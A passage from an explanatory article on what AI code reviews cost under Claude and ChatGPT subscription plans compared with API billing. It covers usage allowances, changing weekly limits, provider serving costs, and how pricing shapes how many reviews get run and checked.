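| Any plan-based review past the limit, with usage credits on | Usage credits at API rates |

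`claude -p` runs Claude from a script, and the Agent SDK is Anthropic's toolkit for building custom agents. Anthropic's managed Code Review has its own price per review, so the subscription allowance probably doesn't cover it.

Anthropic nearly separated scripted reviews from interactive use in its subscription plans. On May 13, 2026, it announced that from June 15, `claude -p`, the Agent SDK and third-party tools would draw on a monthly credit of $20 for Pro, $100 for Max and $200 for the top plan. Once the credit ran out, users would have to pay API rates or stop. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, explained the change to its users on May 14 and called it a major cost increase. It put the previous subsidy for agent use at 15 to 30 times the price of the plan.

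A user on the $200 plan who ran 600 scripted reviews a month at $1.50 each would have had 133 covered by the credit and paid about $700 for the other 467. The same reviews run by subagents in an interactive Claude Code session would still have drawn on the ordinary allowance, so the user could have avoided the charge by starting them by hand.

Anthropic paused the change on June 15, the day it was due to take effect. On October 7 it added monthly API credits to the Max and Team plans and kept scripted use in the allowance. *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that `claude -p` and the SDK still draw on the plan when the user signs in with it. An Ultra subscriber can now run about 133 of those reviews on the API credits and the other 467 on the allowance, if the allowance is large enough.

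According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, subscribers must claim the credits by linking an API account, and unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. The credits don't cover interactive Claude Code or usage beyond the plan's limits. A Team plan pools its members' credits up to $500 a month. For a subscriber with no other use for the API, scripted reviews are a good way to spend the credits, and they don't count against the plan's main allowance.

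A company can't use one employee's subscription to review everyone's code. Under Anthropic's terms for Claude Code, the advertised limits assume ordinary individual use, and developers may not route other people's requests through a subscription. Anthropic tells developers who build products or services to use API keys. A programmer can run a reviewer on their own changes under a personal plan, but anyone offering a review service to customers has to pay API prices.

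Claude Code also keeps a subscriber's conversation in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes, so a review in the same session can still reuse it after a half-hour break. Subscribers therefore save less by opening a fresh session. Once a subscriber starts drawing on usage credits, which are billed by the token, the cache lifetime drops to five minutes unless they change a setting, so a long session can become more expensive.

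### How much review fits in a plan

In June 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid individual plan from Anthropic and OpenAI and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached its weekly limit. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* reports that the $200 Claude plan provided about $8,000 worth of tokens a month at API rates, and the $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000. People had commonly assumed a maximum of about $2,000.

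At the June rate, 600 reviews worth $900 would have used about 11% of the Claude plan. But Anthropic had raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from May 13 to August 19, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Without that promotion, the plan's $8,000 of usage would have been about $5,300, and the same reviews would have used 17%. Either way, the reviews would have fit only if the subscriber had that much of the plan left unused.

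These figures are maximums, and ordinary use is far lower. Willison checked 30 days of coding in May and found he had used $1,200 worth of tokens at API prices on a $100 Claude plan and $980 worth on a $100 ChatGPT plan. The total of about $2,180 is 11 times the $200 he paid, compared with 40 and 70 times in SemiAnalysis's test. Willison describes his use as moderately heavy, so the typical subscriber probably uses less.

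API-equivalent value also overstates what a review costs the provider. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of how much of the allowance a subscriber can use before the company stops making a gross profit: 10% on the $200 Claude plan and 5.7% on the $200 ChatGPT plan. Combined with the maximums, these imply a cost of serving each dollar's worth of tokens at list price:

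Claude: $200 / (10% × $8,000) = $0.25

ChatGPT: $200 / (5.7% × $14,000) ≈ $0.25

By these estimates, a $1.50 review costs the provider about 38 cents, and a Claude subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost Anthropic about $2,000 a month. The results for the two companies are so close that SemiAnalysis may have assumed the same ratio for both, in which case they aren't independent measurements.

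Heavy subscribers are still expensive to serve. In October, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) estimated in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* that subscriptions brought in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but could take more than 40% of the computing power it uses to run models for customers. This gives providers a strong reason to tighten limits, so subscribers can't count on continuing to get hundreds of reviews at no extra charge.

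The ranking also reversed between the June and October measurements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in October the $200 Claude plan with Opus 5.5 provided about five times the API-equivalent value of OpenAI's plan with GPT-6.1 Sol. Between the two tests, OpenAI had halved the usage on its $200 plan and both companies had released new models.

According to Megalaa and colleagues, a plan has no single dollar value, because providers weight models and token types differently in the allowance than in their API prices. In the exploring review, cached text accounts for $0.475 of the $1.50. If a plan ignored cached text but otherwise followed API prices, the review would use as much of the allowance as $1.03 of work without cached text. If the plan weighted cached text more heavily than the API does, a reviewer that kept rereading a large codebase would use the allowance faster than its API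 price suggests. Users therefore need to test a plan on their own reviews to compare it with the API.

Megalaa and colleagues measured these weights by sending repeated requests dominated by one type of token and watching the provider's usage meter. A subscriber can make a rougher measurement by reading the meter before and after 20 typical reviews, with nothing else running. If the weekly figure rises by 4 percentage points, each review uses about 0.2% of the weekly allowance, which is enough for about 500 reviews. Claude Code's `/usage` command also shows the share of recent usage that came from subagents, but it counts only sessions on the same machine.

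### Limits that keep changing

A test like this goes out of date quickly. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported a permanent increase from September 14, after the larger temporary one. Gangwar (2026), in *Bad news*, describes how OpenAI removed the five-hour limit on Codex after releasing GPT-5.6, then restored it on August 25 for Plus subscribers but not Pro subscribers. A Plus subscriber who had been running a day's reviews in one batch then had to spread them out.

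An allowance can also shrink without any change to the advertised plan. In November, OpenAI emailed subscribers that it had been undercounting usage for some GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol requests. Gupta (2026) reports in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email contained no figures and that, after the correction, subscribers reached their limits sooner at the same monthly price. TechRadar's *'I'm already down 25% in seven minutes!'* quotes a Plus user on how fast the limits ran out. That is one person's experience, but it is a reason to check the meter before starting a large batch of reviews.

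GitHub went further with Copilot, its coding assistant, and in June 2026 replaced a fixed number of premium requests with billing by tokens, despite complaints from developers. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article described using up $10 of included credit in the first four or five hours of a project and buying another $15. At $1.50 per review, $10 would pay for six. A plan like this is close to prepaid API billing, because the included usage is worth little more than the fee and most work beyond it costs extra.

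### Too little review and too much

The payment scheme should make little difference to how much review is worth running, as long as a person checks the findings. With the earlier assumptions of 1.4 real errors and $22.50 of checking time per review, these are the smallest average losses per error at which a $1.50 review pays for itself:

| What happens to the findings | API billing | Plan with spare allowance |
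|---|---|---|
| A person checks each one | $17 | $16 |
| An agent acts on them without a human check | $1.07 | $0 |

Free tokens lower the threshold by only a dollar when a person checks the findings. Without that check, they remove the threshold, but the second row leaves out the tokens used for repairs and the damage bad repairs can do.

People don't necessarily weigh a review's price against its benefit, because the bill shows only the token cost. Under API billing, a manager sees $900 for 600 reviews but no entry for the bugs they prevented, so reviews are easy to cut even where each one costs far less than the errors it would catch. A fixed monthly budget can be worse than a high price. If a team allows $300 a month for reviews and spends it by the tenth, a change to the payment system on the eleventh gets no review, even though the team paid to review corrections to comments earlier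 that month. Ranking changes by risk, as Cloudflare does, would direct the money to the changes where a missed error would cost the most.

A spare allowance encourages subscribers to run more reviews than they can check. At the same rate, checking 600 reviews would take 225 hours, more than a full-time month for one person. A subscriber who runs that many because they are free will have to ignore most of the findings or hand them to an agent. Repeated reviews of one piece of work also produce extra false positives, which a subscriber has to sort through just as an API user does.

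Many subscribers could probably make this mistake. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025, its email to subscribers, *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of users. Most of the others could have run an extra review without reaching the weekly limit. The email also listed running Claude around the clock in the background among the usage patterns straining the system. It doesn't show how much of that background work was useful, and both limits and habits have changed since then.

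In the broadband study, Nevo, Turner and Williams used their estimates to simulate different tariffs and found that usage-based pricing eliminated low-value traffic. Charging for tokens could similarly eliminate reviews of trivial changes. But a household can usually judge what another film is worth, whereas a programmer doesn't know before a review whether it will find anything. Charging for each review could therefore discourage valuable ones too.

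A subscriber can run an unnecessary review early in the week and skip an important one later. On Monday, with most of the weekly allowance left, a third review of a slide deck seems free. By Friday, the subscriber has used 95% of the allowance and skips the review of a database change to save enough usage to finish the change. Setting aside part of the allowance for the riskiest changes, or paying $1.50 in usage credits on Friday, would have made that review possible.
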